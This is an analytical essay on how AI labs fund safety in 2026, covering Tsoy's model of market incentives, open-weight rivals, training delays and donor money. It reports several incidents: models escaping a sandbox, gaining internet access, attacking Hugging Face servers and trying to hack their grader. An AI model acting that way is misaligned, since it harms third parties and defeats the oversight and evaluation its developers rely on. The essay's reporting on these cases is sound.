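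But both labs could raise capital easily in 2026, so a lack of money did not force them to choose between safety and their capability plans. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. If each of the 100 engineers costs $1 million a year, together they cost $100 million a year, or less than 0.1% of that cash. Anthropic could easily have afforded to hire 100 more people, so it may have reassigned its own engineers because people who know its systems are scarce, or because moving them was faster than hiring.

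Computing power was also scarce. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Shortages of skilled staff and computing power seem to limit these two labs more than a lack of money does, although this evidence comes from a year when investors were unusually generous.

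### When a free rival leaves safety spending unchanged

A lab may also spend on safety because customers will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this incentive mathematically. In its scenario, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The AI model saves the agencies money but sometimes makes an expensive mistake that the agency must pay for, such as giving wrong legal advice about canceling a booking.

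The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, *n*, which Tsoy measures in training examples. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add *k* examples of its own, and the agencies then compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive mistakes are, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces them. The number *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to an agency than its own. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but they help every agency at once.

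An agency that wants the equivalent of 150 of its own examples would then add only 50. If the provider did more, the agency would do less, and the combined total would stay at 150 until the provider's work alone exceeded that.

#### Why the provider spends too little

A safer model is worth more to each agency, so the provider can charge more for it. But because the provider has to bargain, it receives only part of the added value. Suppose it receives half, it charges a flat subscription fee, and *ρ* is 0.5. By Tsoy's formulas, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the combined profit of the provider and agencies, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own.

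Charging agencies by the token further reduces the provider's safety training. A token fee raises an agency's cost on every sale, which makes the agency less competitive and lowers the fee it will accept. With five agencies selling fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider would do about half as much safety training as with flat fees. This could matter for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from usage-based charges.

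Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect on their own safety spending. An agency that makes fewer mistakes can take business from the others, so each spends more than would be best for the group.

#### What open weights change

If the agencies can download a free model, each can bargain for a lower fee because it has a better fallback. But the free model doesn't change how much the fee rises when the provider makes its own model safer.

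Suppose each agency values the provider's model at 100 and the free model at 60, and that more safety training would add 10 to the value of the provider's model.

| For each agency | No free model | Free model available |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using the provider's model instead of the next best option | 100 | 40 |
| Provider's fee, at half of the gain | 50 | 20 |
| Fee after the extra safety training | 55 | 25 |
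| Increase in the fee | 5 | 5 |

With ten agencies, the extra training brings in 50 whether or not the free model exists, so if it costs 40, the provider should pay for it in both cases. This is why Tsoy finds that open weights lower the provider's fees but don't change its safety investment.

The result applies to agencies that stay with the provider. An agency that switches to the free model loses the provider's safety training and has to do its own, so its total may be lower.

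#### A provider that must pay from its fees

Tsoy assumes that the provider can finance any investment that earns more than it costs. But suppose nobody will lend to it, and it must pay for safety from the fees it collects, after spending 170 to develop its model. Without the free model, it collects 500 and has 330 left, which covers safety training that costs 40. With the free model, it collects 200 and has only 30 left, so it can't afford all the training, even though the training would bring in 50.

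The provider wants to spend as much on safety as before but has run out of money. An investor should be willing to lend it the missing 10, since the training earns back what it costs. Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, is close to the case Tsoy describes. A lab that investors no longer fund would be closer to the case of a provider that must pay from its fees.

The provider also has to cover the cost of developing its model. With the free model and the extra training, it collects 250 and spends 40 on safety, so if development costs more than 210, it will leave the market and its safety spending will end.

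Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that training can steadily reduce. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about refunds, but probably not for research on whether a future model might resist being shut down. The result therefore offers little reassurance about safety work that customers don't pay for.

### Delay as a form of spending

Some of the labs' largest safety costs in 2026 may have come from delay. OpenAI slowed its work several times after August, and Anthropic postponed training its next model in November.

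| When in 2026 | Lab | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of advanced models | A model had escaped its sandbox |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's persistence made unauthorized behavior a concern |
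| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until January | It wanted better security and alignment first |

Axios reported that the August pause covered some reinforcement learning and would last two weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the dates of the September pause.

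In a separate decision, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to keep that persistence without encouraging unauthorized actions.

#### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

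In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing the improvement of AI models. He wrote that AI had begun to advance much faster that summer, mainly because labs were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the models.

Amodei was also worried by the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked servers at Hugging Face. He described the models as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

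He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent an agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

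*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly labs could use new models to improve their successors, and let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company might extend the delay. Amodei said that no security incident had caused it. According to Deutscher, OpenAI took a similar step with its next flagship model.

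#### Whether free models affected the delays

Prices and lost customers do not appear in any of these explanations, but Amodei did consider rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race.

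If Chinese labs kept advancing at the same pace, a six-week delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month one. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so open-weight models help determine how long Anthropic can wait, though a closed Chinese model would shorten the lead just as much.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder, which caused Chinese labs to fall behind and made the American labs less afraid of losing their lead. If so, weaker competition from free models helped make the delay possible. The guess is plausible, but Dearnaley offered no direct evidence.

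#### What a delay costs

If a new model would add $1 billion a month to a lab's gross profit, a six-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times the yearly cost of 100 engineers at $1 million each. The lab could recover some of this by using the idle chips to serve customers, especially when chips are scarce.

A delay may also set a lab back less than it appears to. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, although embedded evaluators might be able to.

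Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leading lab has less to lose if everyone slows down together, and Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time without "sacrificing commercial advantage". Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favorably.

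Anthropic's decision to delay by itself is stronger evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices than its call for coordination is. In February the company had argued against pausing alone, and Mowshowitz concluded from its October prospectus that it would not slow down by itself. It did slow down alone a month later, but for a limited time and soon after raising a record amount of money.

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't. He also objected that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race, even if it encourages them to adopt better safety practices too.

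#### How much time the delay buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. If it kept doing this as AI began to automate AI research, the forecasters expect the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a legal requirement would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

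These estimates measure only how long AI capabilities are delayed. Anthropic's security engineers still get six more weeks to prepare to protect the next model's weights, which may be valuable even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only days. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. A lead of 6 to 12 months over China is far too short for that without an international agreement.

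### Money that depends on the value of labs

Some money for safety comes from people and foundations that own shares in the labs. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, Fortune reported in October 2026. For every 1% of Anthropic that the founders own, the pledged shares would be worth $12 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share sale. If free models made investors expect lower profits and the valuation halved, they would be worth $6 billion.

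OpenAI's nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company in an October 2025 restructuring. The stake was then worth about $130 billion, and the foundation announced $25 billion of spending on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. A 20% fall in OpenAI's value would have reduced the stake by $26 billion, more than all the announced spending.

In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a smaller funder writes that the amount they give also rises and falls with their net worth. They add that their giving is needed more if AI progresses faster. By another participant's count, grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

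This money therefore offers little protection against the income effect. If a free model lowers a lab's profits and valuation, the lab's own budget and the donations could both shrink. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and holding other investments, which is easier once a lab's shares trade publicly.

Donors may also choose other causes. The founders promised to give their wealth away, but they didn't promise to spend it on AI safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Such a split could affect where some of the money goes.

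### Customers, recruits and minimum standards

Amodei argues that competition can also raise safety standards. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

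If skilled staff are scarcer than money, the advantage in recruiting could be a strong incentive to spend on safety. Suppose an engineer would accept $100,000 less a year to work at a lab they trust. A lab with 1,000 such engineers could then spend up to $100 million a year on practices that earn their trust without losing money. The evidence for this advantage comes from the head of a company that benefits from its reputation for safety, so confirmation from companies that lost candidates would be useful.

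The evidence about customers is weaker. Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. But downloads don't measure how much customers would pay for alignment research, because the app is free to download and people may have downloaded it because they admired the company's stand against the government.

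A government can protect safety spending more directly by setting a minimum. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, so the accord covers two major American sponsors of open models as well as the leading closed labs. If they all have similar costs, none falls far behind the others by spending more on safety. But the accord is voluntary and doesn't include Chinese developers, and a company can have a safety team and an auditor without giving the team many chips.

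Amodei's proposed law would be stricter. In Tsoy's calculations, a required minimum never lowers safety investment, but it reduces profits, and a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market. A free rival makes this exit more likely because it reduces the provider's income from fees. The government could instead subsidize safety training, which would raise safety investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense.

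### Safety research with downloadable models

The access effect could make up for some of the safety work that closed labs give up. Outside researchers can use the weights to check a developer's claims about its model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

A count of the models used in safety papers would be a good measure of this effect. Dunivin's count, in which open-weight and GPT models were nearly level in 2026, covers all of science. The open-weight share could be higher in safety research, because many experiments require the weights, or lower, because researchers want to study the most capable models, which are closed.

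The two studies of R1 that Casper and colleagues cite show that the access effect exists but not how large it is. Casper and colleagues also list 16 unsolved technical problems and found little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models, so easy access to models hasn't been enough to produce that research.

Money limits what outside researchers can do. If Anthropic had devoted 5% of its $4.1 billion of training and research computing in 2025 to safety, it would have spent $205 million, five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2024. The 5% is an assumption, but outside funders could need a sum of this size to replace a modest share of one lab's research.

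Outside researchers can sometimes achieve more with less money. A free model saves them the cost of training one, and a university can publish results that a lab might keep private. But they usually study models several months behind the frontier, and a problem may first appear in a model that nobody outside its developer can download. Embedded evaluators could examine such a model without its release. But they would need the developer's permission, whereas a university can keep studying K3 without Moonshot's permission.

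### What sponsors of open models spend on safety

Most evidence about sponsors comes from individual projects. OpenAI tested what a malicious user could do with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Neither example includes a cost figure to compare with a closed lab's safety budget.

Some protection may be fairly cheap. Casper and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of training data using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For a model that costs $200 million to train, that would be less than $2 million. Filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and the effect lasts after users download the weights.

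The filtering also removed many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful. Another team found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Filtering seems better at keeping out knowledge of a whole scientific field than at preventing bad behavior, such as agreeing to harmful requests. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter, because people need much of the same knowledge to defend computers.

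At least one Chinese sponsor, Z.ai, gives some staff time to safety. It supplied three of the eight contributors to a framework it developed with Concordia AI. The framework recommends that developers set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before releasing a model openly, because they can't add the usual protections afterward. It doesn't show how much Z.ai spends on following this advice.

Its list of risks also leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. That may be reasonable for deciding whether to release a finished model. But a sponsor that trains a frontier model still has to consider whether it can control the model, and this work costs money whether or not it publishes the weights.

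Sponsors have less commercial reason than closed labs to pay for safety. In Tsoy's model, a provider recovers part of its safety spending by charging more for a safer AI model, but a sponsor that gives its model away has no fee to raise. The sponsor may still gain indirectly. Alibaba, for example, could rent more computers to banks if the banks trusted Qwen.

A sponsor also avoids some of a closed lab's continuing costs. A closed lab has to filter its customers' requests and investigate suspicious accounts for as long as it sells a model. After an open release, hosting companies and users have to do this work, and some won't. If the sponsor later finds a flaw and pays to repair it, the repair helps only those who choose to install the new version.
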